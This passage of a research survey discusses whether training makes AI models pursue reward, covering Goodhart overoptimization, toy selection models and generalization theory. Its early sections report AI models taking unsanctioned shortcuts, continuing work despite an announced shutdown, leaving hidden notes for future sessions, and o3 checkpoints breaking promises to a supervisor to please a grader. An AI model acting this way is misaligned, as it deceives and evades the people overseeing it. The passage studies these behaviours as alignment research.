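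Imitation of human text explains some of the results. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the training data contain many examples of people deceiving others and accumulating power. Hoscilowicz's base models, trained mainly to predict text, still produced instrumental answers about a quarter of the time even when the prompt forbade them. Imitation explains the office jobs less well, because a model acting out a familiar story about a rogue AI should respond to dramatic stakes, and these models responded much more to a broken procedure.

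Training on task completion fits that pattern better. It would also explain why models kept working despite an announced shutdown when they thought they were supposed to finish the math problems, and stopped when the instructions were clear. This explanation is partly compatible with instrumental convergence, which requires a goal that training can supply. But the two predict different things about whether a system gathers more power than its current job requires. GLM-5.1 took exactly the 500 credits it was short, though an agent keeping its options open would have had reason to take more. The job that came closest to testing for open-ended self-preservation gave models a chance to leave hidden notes for their future sessions. That job and three others accounted for only 13 of the 86 shortcuts.

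## Does reinforcement learning produce systems that pursue reward?

If training gives a model a goal, reward is the obvious candidate. Reinforcement learning textbooks define an agent's aim as the highest expected total reward. Taken literally, this suggests that an advanced system might seize control of whatever computes its score. Alex Turner, whose power-seeking theorems had treated reward as what an agent pursues, rejected this view in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Both sides accept the same mathematics but disagree about what networks learn from training.

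### One equation, two readings

Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected total reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind for language models, change the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

where the advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ turns out than the policy's average in state $s$. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest become less likely. On the textbook reading, this is a way of climbing $J$, so enough of it should produce an agent that maximizes reward. Turner pointed out that reward enters the equation only as a multiplier on an update, which happens after the action. The network need not contain any representation of reward.

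These readings are compatible because $J$ depends only on behavior. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes one of Turner's examples, an AI with a learned routine that grabs trash whenever its trash detector fires near the center of its view. Reward for collecting trash strengthens that routine, and the AI can score perfectly without any concept of a score. Turner also forecast that deep reinforcement learning agents would not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake, but the equation can't establish whether that forecast is correct.

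A toy model from the research group Geodesic makes the gap between behavior and motive precise. Suppose a model approaches a coding task in one of three ways. In 20% of attempts it tries to help the user, in 10% it tries to please the grader (the program or model that scores its work), and in 70% it flounders. Either motive earns a reward of 1, and floundering earns 0. Each approach $i$ has an adjustable score $\theta_i$, and its probability $\pi_i$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. Gradient ascent then gives

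$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for approach $i$ and $\bar r$ is the average reward. The average starts at 0.3, so both motives have an advantage of 0.7. Helping comes up twice as often, though, so its score rises at a rate of 0.14 while grader-pleasing rises at 0.07. By the time the model succeeds 99% of the time, the ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to about 14:1. If the starting odds had been reversed, the same rewards would have produced a model that nearly always tries to please the grader, and nobody could tell the two training runs apart by their scores.

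When one approach earns more reward, the textbook reading is more accurate. Geodesic also considered a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but can cheat on all of them. If cheating starts out rare, the model learns the honest approach first, then switches to cheating with enough further training. Geodesic adds that this does not prove language models behave the same way.

### When the reward is a flawed measure

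A system can gain reward by cheating only because the reward differs from what developers want. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) expressed this effect as a set of curves.

Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train a language model to score well on it. Gao and colleagues let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people, so that they could measure true quality cheaply, and trained smaller proxy models on its judgments. They then optimized against the proxies in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They measured how far the outputs had moved from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler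 (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with different constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Both curves rise, peak and fall, even while the proxy's score keeps climbing. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies tolerated more optimization.

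Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data, rather than deriving them from first principles. But they chose the best-of-$n$ formula before collecting any data beyond a divergence of about 6 (around 1,000 samples), and it extrapolated well to about 10 (around 60,000 samples). This was a quantitative prediction made in advance, though it covers only one experimental setup. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found similar declines in methods such as direct preference optimization, which train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Sometimes the decline began before the model had gone through the training data once.

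*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is an attempt to derive when such failures should be severe. Developers usually subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, hoping to keep the model close to its sensible starting point. The proxy reward can be written as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is error. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, then some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no gain in true quality.

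To see why, suppose a policy produces answers with errors in the top billionth of the original model's output 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is only about 0.15. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, those answers have an error of about 6, so the average reward rises by about 0.06. If instead the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, the errors exceed 31,000 and the average reward rises by more than 300, so the penalty would hardly restrain the policy.

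Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models meet the theorem's condition. They examined the scores of sampled text and adapted a search method to look for token sequences with extreme scores. The results were consistent with light tails, so the condition apparently did not hold and the theorem did not predict catastrophe for those reward models. Light tails do not guarantee good behavior, however. The paper's reassuring theorem for light-tailed error also assumes that error is independent of quality, which is doubtful if, for example, a reward model overrates long answers. A dependence like this may explain why quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments without the catastrophe that the first theorem describes.

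Neither result shows what a model is trying to do. Best-of-$n$ sampling over-optimizes a proxy without changing the model's parameters, so over-optimization can't be evidence that a model has learned to want reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking. Reward hacking means taking unintended actions that score well, like the boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting points but had no concept of reward. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will score well and acting on it. A reward-seeker might avoid cheating on a coding test because it expects the grader to notice, in which case its behavior would look exactly as intended.

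### A model of selection among motives

A theory of when reward-seeking emerges therefore has to describe competition between ways of thinking that may produce the same behavior. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes this competition informally. A pattern of computation gains influence to the extent that it causes behavior that training reinforces, and its final influence also depends on how likely it was to begin with. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 forum post, turns this account into a toy model.

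The model sorts every attempt at a task into attempts with reward-seeking reasoning and attempts without it. In each training environment, let $p$ be the probability of reward-seeking, $s_R$ the average reward when it occurs, and $s_L$ the average reward when it doesn't. The post calls $s_R$ the reward-seeking skill and $s_L$ the local skill, meaning whatever habits work in that environment. Expected reward is

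$$J = p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_L$$

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, so the model writes each as an S-shaped function of an unbounded variable, $p = \sigma(z)$, $s_R = \sigma(x)$ and $s_L = \sigma(y)$. In a single environment, following the gradient gives

$$\dot z = \alpha_z\, p(1-p)(s_R - s_L), \qquad \dot x = \alpha_x\, p\, s_R(1-s_R), \qquad \dot y = \alpha_y (1-p)\, s_L(1-s_L)$$

where a dot means rate of change. The first equation is the selection equation: reward-seeking spreads when it currently earns more than the alternative. The other two describe practice, since each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it. The constants $\alpha$ are learnabilities, which set how quickly each quantity responds to training.

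If reward-seeking starts in 1% of attempts, with $s_R = 0.6$, $s_L = 0.4$ and every learnability equal to 1, it has the advantage. But $z$ rises at only about 0.002 while $y$ rises at about 0.24, so the local skill catches up long before reward-seeking has spread, and the advantage disappears.

The result changes when training covers many environments, because learning in one can transfer to others. Suppose that there are 1,000 environments like this one, that reward-seeking and its skill transfer perfectly between them, and that local skills don't transfer at all. Training in all 1,000 raises the same $z$, which grows at a rate of about 2, eight times as fast as each local skill, so reward-seeking takes over before the local skills can catch up.

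The post's main prediction is therefore that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. It also predicts a threshold number of environments above which reward-seeking becomes dominant. The threshold is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. In simulations where environments differed in their skills and starting odds, the pattern held as long as reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred no worse than local skills.

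The result depends mostly on those conditions. The post's author calls several of them unrealistic, including the strict division of attempts into two kinds and the assumption that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help when thinking about it. A commenter objected that arithmetic also transfers widely but isn't reward-seeking. The equations don't specify that the pattern that spreads is reward-seeking, and they would describe careful checking of one's work just as well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training would favor equally, and regards it as far from certain that any of them will arise.

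### Tracking traits through training

Other recent work drops the assumption of two kinds of reasoning and follows any measurable trait, such as how often a model's answers contain an apology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a description of how such traits change and arrived at the Price equation from evolutionary biology. When traits pass on unchanged, that equation is

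$$\Delta \bar T = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, T)}{\bar w}$$

where $T$ is the trait, $w$ is fitness, and the bars denote averages. Suppose 40% of answers contain an apology, apologetic answers earn 0.7 on average, and the others earn 0.5. If a round of training multiplied each answer's probability by its reward, the covariance would be 0.048 and the average fitness 0.58, so apologies would rise by about 8 percentage points. They would rise even if the grader ignored apologies and was really rewarding careful work that happened to come with them. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. In language models trained by reinforcement learning, their estimates closely tracked the changes they measured by sampling.

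*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has the same aim. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers report verifying it on several training pipelines and models. They want shared measurements to settle arguments that have so far been qualitative.

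These are better tested than the toy model, but the tests mostly show that they account for changes already measured. The Price equation holds for anything that varies and gets copied at different rates. Using it requires measuring the covariance between trait and reward, which changes as the model learns. A good match over a stretch of training shows that the measurements capture what is driving the change. Forecasting whether next year's model will seek reward also requires knowing how the covariance will develop, which the toy model is meant to predict from its skills, learnabilities and transfers.

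### Opposite beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides the most direct evidence. A model that serves its developers and one that serves its grader behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model and trained them further on synthetic documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The more the copies' behavior then differs in the direction of what each believes the grader rewards, the more reward-seeking the model is. The researchers put the claims in training documents because a capable model might recognize a test if it read them in a prompt.

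They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one coding task, the model had made an explicit promise to a supervisor and could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
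|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Later in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The later version was the more honest of the two when it believed that honesty paid.

A second set of tests used morally neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 coding evaluations. The grader's supposed preference again tended to have more influence as the run went on, though the increase was uneven across evaluations. When the documents set users' preferences against leadership's, with no grader involved, the results stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This comparison helps rule out the possibility that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents. The method also detected a known difference between models that the researchers had not trained themselves. The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader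 by 33 points on average, and versions of it trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

Schoen, a co-author of the paper, describes a separate toy environment in which capabilities training made a model favor hints about reward over direct instructions. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the main effect. The toy model could fit this result, since Olmo's training might have been too narrow, or reward-seeking too rare at the start, to cross the threshold. Until someone measures those quantities, the theory could fit either result.

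The o3 experiment counts against Turner's forecast, at least in its broad form, because training made one model's behavior depend heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The experiment doesn't show that the model valued reward for its own sake, since Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers a model that pleases graders as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. It also doesn't contradict Turner's mathematical point, which the researchers cite when they explain that a model can earn high reward without representing reward at all.

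The experiment supports the selection models' general idea that reinforcement learning can amplify reward-seeking. This was not much of an advance prediction, because *Physics of RL* built its toy model partly to explain reward-seeking reasoning already seen in real models. Testing the toy model's main prediction requires comparing models trained on few environments with models trained on many. Højmark and colleagues compared only stages of a single run, and they did not measure skill gaps, learnabilities or transfer. To test the prediction, *Physics of RL* proposes giving a small language model a known advantage from reward-seeking, training it on one environment at a time to measure transfer, and then checking whether training on more environments lets a rarer habit win.

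Developers already have to make decisions that depend on the answer, such as whether to use inoculation prompting. With this technique, they tell a model during training that cheating is allowed, so that any cheating counts as following instructions and doesn't strengthen a motive to game the grader. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that the technique might instead strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to particular environments, and that nobody can yet predict which will happen.

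## Why did classical theory misjudge how well large networks generalize?

A model generalizes when what it learned in training carries over to new situations. For simpler tasks, such as labeling photographs, statisticians have had a mathematical theory of generalization since the 1970s. The theory guarantees that a model will do about as well on new data as on its training data if training picks it from a limited enough range of possible models. Large neural networks violate that condition, so many people expected them to generalize badly, but they generalized well.

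### The classical bound

Suppose someone writes down a single model before seeing any data, then measures its error rate on $n$ examples. This works like an opinion poll. The chance that the measured rate falls below the true rate by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Training is different because it chooses the model after seeing the examples, so it may choose one that merely got lucky on them. The classical remedy is to require that no model in the whole class $\mathcal{H}$ of candidates gets that lucky. With $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidates, the chance that at least one does is at most $|\mathcal{H}|$ times larger. Setting this chance equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

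$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Test error is the error rate on new examples from the same source as the training data, and the generalization gap is the difference between test and training error. A "uniform convergence" guarantee covers every candidate model at once.

When a class has infinitely many models, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines have a VC dimension of 3 because they can split some sets of three points in a plane in all eight ways, but can't split any set of four points in all sixteen. More parameters usually mean a higher VC dimension, though *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) mentions a family of sine curves with one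 parameter and infinite VC dimension.

The bound works well for small models. A model with 20 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, comes from a class of $2^{640}$ candidates. With 50,000 training examples and $\delta$ at 5%, its gap is at most 6.7 percentage points. For a modest image network with 1,649,402 parameters, the same formula gives a limit of about 1,900 points, which is uninformative because error rates cannot exceed 100%. Lowering that limit to 10 points would take about 1.8 billion training images.

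### Networks that memorize noise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment suggesting that a better way of counting would not fix the bound. They trained that 1.6-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training. Even without regularization (standard techniques that discourage a network from memorizing its data), it correctly labeled every training image and 85.75% of the test images. When they replaced the training labels with random ones, the network again got every training image right, but only 9.78% of the test images, about what guessing would achieve.

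Both runs used the same network, training method and number of images, so a bound calculated from only those three things must be the same for both. The gap was about 90 points in the second run, so the bound must be at least that large for the first run too, where the gap was 14. The experiment also undermined the idea that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of the class, since it should then have failed to fit the random labels.

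This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees good generalization under certain conditions and implies nothing about what happens otherwise. The mistake was in the advice people drew from the theorem. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". Like the forecasts people based on the no-free-lunch theorem, this warning needs an extra premise, namely that a model without a guarantee will fail.

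### The second descent

In the textbook picture, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gets larger, falling while the model picks up real patterns and then rising as it starts to fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Mikhail Belkin and colleagues extended this curve to a pattern they called "double descent". Test error rises as a model approaches the size at which it can just fit the training data perfectly, but beyond that size it falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

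A simple linear model shows how extra parameters can help. In this example, the model is trained on a single example with a target of 1, using one weak feature with a value of 0.1. It needs a weight of 10 to fit the example, so a difference of 0.1 in that feature changes the prediction by 1. If the model also has a second feature with a value of 1, infinitely many pairs of weights fit, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the pair with the smallest sum of squares, about 0.10 and 0.99. The same difference in the weak feature then changes the prediction by only 0.01. The model was at its worst when it had exactly enough parameters to fit the data, because only one solution was possible. Very wide networks can behave approximately like linear models of this kind, an approximation known as the neural tangent kernel.

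Double descent surprised most of the field, but Wilson traces it to work from 1989. It also occurs in methods other than neural networks. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, a 2023 critique found that the U-shaped error curve returns for several of those methods if one counts the parameters effectively in use, though the critique did not cover deep networks.

### Measuring the trained network

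After 2016, theorists tried to replace the parameter count in their bounds with a property of the trained network. Many of the new bounds used norms, which measure how large the weights are or how far they moved during training. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter checked how such bounds change with more data. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, updating the weights after every image. With ten times as much data, test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, while the bounds grew by a factor of nearly 5. The problem was less severe when each update used more images.

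Nagarajan and Kolter then argued that the problem is uniform convergence itself. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and it reached low test error. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of these new points, although the new set, taken by itself, is as typical a random sample as the original. A uniform guarantee must hold for nearly all typical samples and every network that training might produce, so it has to cover this pairing of a good network with a sample on which it fails completely. The bound on the gap between training and test error therefore rises to nearly 100 percentage points.

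The network's boundary between the spheres was evidently right almost everywhere but bent in tiny regions around the training points. This argument is strong, but it concerns bounds that restrict error in both directions, and here the sample makes the network look worse than it is, which is the harmless direction. Nagarajan and Kolter note that all existing techniques in effect bound both directions. They also leave open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with explicit regularization.

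*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested over 40 proposed measures on more than 10,000 image networks. The networks differed in seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, and the paper checked whether those with a higher score on a measure also had a larger generalization gap. In the table, 1 means the measure ranks the networks perfectly, 0 means it is useless, and −1 means it ranks them exactly backwards.

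| Measure | All networks | When only depth changes |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.909 |
| Bound using the product of layer norms | −0.537 | −0.908 |
| Path norm (sums over routes through the network) | 0.373 | 0.934 |
| A PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.824 |

VC dimension correlated negatively with the gap between training and test error, since deeper networks have a higher VC dimension but had smaller gaps. The measures that best predicted the gap were based on sharpness, meaning how quickly the training error rises when the parameters change slightly.

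These are averages, and Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that an average can hide complete failures. They compared 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments, judged each by the kind of change it handled worst, and found that none did better than chance. The test is harsh, since a measure can fail it and still be a useful rule of thumb, but it is fair for a measure that is supposed to capture why networks generalize. Such a measure should not predict the wrong direction every time someone makes a particular change.

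The problem persists. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained an image network with two common versions of gradient descent and two learning rates. Test error barely changed, but the path norm changed about a millionfold, and in one case the norm stopped falling steadily as data increased. A PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and the much harder CIFAR-10 photographs.

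### Bounds that count bits

The most successful reply to the random-label experiment drops the requirement to treat all candidates equally. Before seeing the data, one gives each model $h$ a prior weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The same reasoning as before then gives

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If we give each model a weight of roughly $2^{-C}$, where $C$ is the size in bits of its compressed file, then the bound depends on how much the trained network can be compressed rather than on the size of the model class. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this to a distribution over similar networks. When a network has low sharpness, many nearby parameter settings work about equally well, so its parameters can be specified less precisely, in fewer bits. This is one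 reason to expect such networks to generalize.

For the compression bound to guarantee at most 15% error on CIFAR-10, a network that fits all 50,000 training images would have to compress to only about 400 bytes. But the bound does separate real labels from random ones. Fifty thousand random labels with ten options contain about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them all cannot be compressed below that size. The bound on its error is then at least 107%, which correctly guarantees nothing.

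Wilson credits Dziugaite and Roy (2017) with PAC-Bayes bounds that are informative for networks trained on real digits but not for networks trained on noisy ones. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) later proved an upper bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a model with millions of parameters.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, extended this approach to the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. The models they studied were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each parameter compresses to 3 bits, the compressed model takes up only about 0.15 bits per training token, and the guaranteed loss is about 1.8 nats above the training loss of 2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, the guaranteed loss to choosing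 among about 45, and blind guessing to choosing among 50,000. The bound improved as the models grew, but Finzi and colleagues left out the largest model because it did not compress properly.

The guarantee covers only new draws of each next token given the training text that came before it, so it does not extend to entirely new documents. Earlier bounds for whole documents required compressing models more than a hundredfold, which ruined the models' performance.

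All of these bounds are also computed after training, when simply testing the network would be more accurate. A test on 10,000 held-out images gives the network's error to within about 1.2 percentage points at the same level of confidence. The bounds do offer a possible explanation, which is that trained networks generalize because they contain far less information than their size suggests. Zhang and Louis doubt this explanation and argue that even the tightest compression bound fails to track what makes networks generalize.

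### A preference for simple functions

Wilson argues that a network with millions of parameters settles on something so compressible because it has a soft preference, meaning that it can represent complicated functions but favors simple ones. Wilson illustrates this with a polynomial that has terms up to $x^{15}$ and a penalty that grows with the power of each term. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one and bends only when it has to. In Wilson's tests, it did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial, whatever the amount of data. The Gaussian process, another old method with a built-in preference for smooth functions, reproduces the random-label results on CIFAR-10.

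Wilson's conclusion that generalization never needed rethinking is partly right. In 1995 David MacKay described fitting models with more parameters than data points as common practice among Bayesian statisticians, so one school already rejected the textbook warning against it. But a theory that allows large models to generalize does not predict that neural networks will. That depends on whether networks actually favor the right solutions, which only experiments could show.

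There is now a fair amount of evidence that neural networks are biased toward simple functions. Goldblum and colleagues found this bias in untrained language models, and Wilson adds that it is stronger in larger ones. In 2022 Chiang and colleagues drew parameters at random until they found a network that fit the training data. These networks generalized about as well as ones trained by gradient descent. Random search is impractical for large tasks, but the result suggests that much of the bias comes from the network's design. Parameter settings that compute simple functions seem to fill most of the volume of parameter space that fits the data, and singular learning theory gives a precise account of this kind of volume.

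In 2020, Valle-Pérez and Louis used the same idea to derive a PAC-Bayes bound from the probability that a network with random parameters would fit the training set. Zhang and Louis found that, unlike the measures they criticized, this bound ranked the digits, clothing and photographs correctly by difficulty and tracked how fast error fell with more data. But the bound treats the network as infinitely wide, so it misses whatever a real network gains by changing its internal representations.

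"Simple" has to mean something fairly specific here, because gradient descent fails to learn the parity of 30 bits even though a very short program can compute it. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that classical theorems link generalization to the size of a class of models, and would apply equally to a small class of very complicated models. They know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of a single model, and that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the model. They think that calling the networks' preference for simple models "Occam's razor" hides a substantial assumption that such models suit the data.

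The compression bounds answer part of this objection. If researchers fix a language in advance and a trained network has a short description in that language, the guarantee holds without assuming that the world is simple. But the mathematics does not ensure that a network trained on photographs will have a short description, and Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that this depends on the data. Simon and colleagues also accept that networks have a bias toward simple functions, and see the unsolved problem as explaining how training and architecture produce it.

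### The information bottleneck

The boldest attempt to describe how training produces simplicity came from Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They measured two quantities for each layer of a network. One was the mutual information $I(X;T)$ between the input $X$ and the layer's activity $T$, which is the number of bits that the activity reveals about the input. The other was $I(T;Y)$, the number of bits it reveals about the correct label $Y$. An ideal layer, in their account, keeps what matters for the label and discards the rest, which means minimizing

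$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the label matters.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw two phases of training in small networks with 12 binary inputs. During a short first phase, the layers gained information about the label. During a much longer second phase, the layers lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness in gradient descent, which usually estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, and proposed that compression makes networks generalize.

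Andrew Saxe and colleagues tested the information bottleneck theory in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), and its main claims failed. The original networks used tanh neurons, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. The compression phase generally disappeared with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and grow without limit for positive ones. Networks without compression could still generalize well. Compression also appeared in tanh networks trained on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness from batches.

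The explanation lies in how the experimenters measured information. They sorted each neuron's output into bins and calculated how well the bins identified the input. For example, a tanh neuron with a weight of 0.5 turns four equally likely inputs, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, into outputs of about 0.24, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.76. With bins of width 0.1, these outputs fall into four different bins, which gives 2 bits of information. If training raises the weight to 5, all four outputs lie between 0.98 and 1, so they share one bin and the measured information drops to zero. A ReLU neuron with a weight of 5 outputs 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, which still fall into different bins. The tanh neuron has not lost any information either, since its four outputs still differ in later decimal places.

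Part of the original idea about compression survived. Saxe and colleagues found that networks did compress the parts of the input that were irrelevant to the task, even if their total information about the input never fell. Simon and colleagues still expect learning to be some form of compression. The strongest evidence for that now comes from the compressed size of trained parameters, which does not depend on how researchers bin neuron activity.

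## What have theories of wide networks and gradient descent predicted?

Training might also favor simple functions because networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) showed this mathematically for networks without nonlinear functions. Other theorists simplified the problem by making networks infinitely wide, or by following only the average path of gradient descent. All of these theories describe the course of training, so they make more specific predictions than a bound on the final error.

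### Strong patterns first

A deep linear network is an ordinary network with the nonlinear functions removed. With one hidden layer, it computes $f(x) = W_2 W_1 x$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of weights. A single matrix could produce the same outputs, so the hidden layer doesn't expand what the network can represent. But it changes how the network learns, because the gradient for each layer depends on the other layer's weights.

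Saxe and colleagues assumed uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. They split the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent patterns called modes, each with a strength $s$. In data about living things, for example, a strong mode might separate animals from plants and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. Let $u$ be how much of a mode the network has learned. If the weights start small and the steps are small, then in suitable units of time

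$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

Learning is slow while $u$ is near zero, then speeds up, and levels off as $u$ approaches $s$. A mode that starts at $u_0$ is half learned at time $\frac{1}{2s}\ln(s/u_0 - 1)$, so stronger modes are learned sooner. With $u_0 = 0.001$, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.04 and a mode of strength 1 at time 3.45. When the strong mode is half learned, the network has learned less than 1% of the weak one. Without a hidden layer, both modes would be half learned at time 0.69, so depth causes the learning to happen in stages.

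Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with networks trained on 32 inputs, each paired with 1,000 features generated by a branching tree. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the formula's curves reasonably well, even though they did not exactly meet its assumptions. A network with tanh neurons did too, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem.

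Simulations had already shown long plateaus followed by sudden improvement, so the theory was partly explaining a known result. The quantitative relationship between a mode's strength and when the network learns it was new. According to Simon and colleagues, later experiments found that nonlinear networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones. This supports the predicted order but not the predicted times, which the formula gives only for linear networks.

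### Infinitely wide networks

The width of a layer is its number of neurons. The output of a network with one hidden layer of width $n$ can be written as

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, \phi(w_i \cdot x)$$

where $\phi$ is the nonlinear function and the weights $a_i$ and $w_i$ start as random numbers of ordinary size. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ keeps the starting output about the same size at any width. Training can then raise the output by 1 by changing each $a_i$ by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$, provided that all the changes help. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, that is 0.01 per weight. As the width grows, each weight moves less and less, although the output still changes as much as it needs to.

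When the weights hardly move, a straight-line approximation around the starting parameters $\theta_0$ stays accurate throughout training. The network then behaves like a linear model, described by the neural tangent kernel:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$$

In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced a kernel that measures how much a training step on the example $x'$ changes the network's output for $x$. As *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) explains, they proved that as the layers of a standard network grow infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed limit and stays fixed during training.

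Suppose there is one training photograph, and each step that raises the network's output for it by 0.02 also raises the output for a second photograph by 0.01. If that ratio never changes, then by the time the first output has risen by 1, the second has risen by 0.5. With many training examples $X$, targets $y$ and squared error as the loss, the same reasoning gives the fully trained network:

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,\big(y - f_0(X)\big)$$

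where $f_0$ is the network's output before training. This is an unusually complete prediction, since it gives the final output for every possible input without any training. Combined with information about the structure of the inputs, it also gives the expected test error for any target function. Simon and colleagues report that such calculations are accurate for networks in this regime, and that they reproduce double descent and some scaling laws.

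Most practical networks are not in this regime. In the infinite-width limit described by the kernel, hidden neurons respond to each input as they did before training. Researchers disagree about how to define feature learning but agree that it requires those responses to change. Suppose the correct label depends on only one combination of a thousand input measurements. A network that learns features can strengthen the weights that detect this combination, while a fixed kernel cannot adapt to it. Theorists have proved that feature learning reduces the number of examples needed for several kinds of target like this, so kernel theory often overstates how much data a real network needs.

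The theorem is correct, and its predictions failed only for networks that did not meet its conditions. Some practical training may come close to meeting them. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing language model further for a narrower purpose, is nearly linear in this sense.

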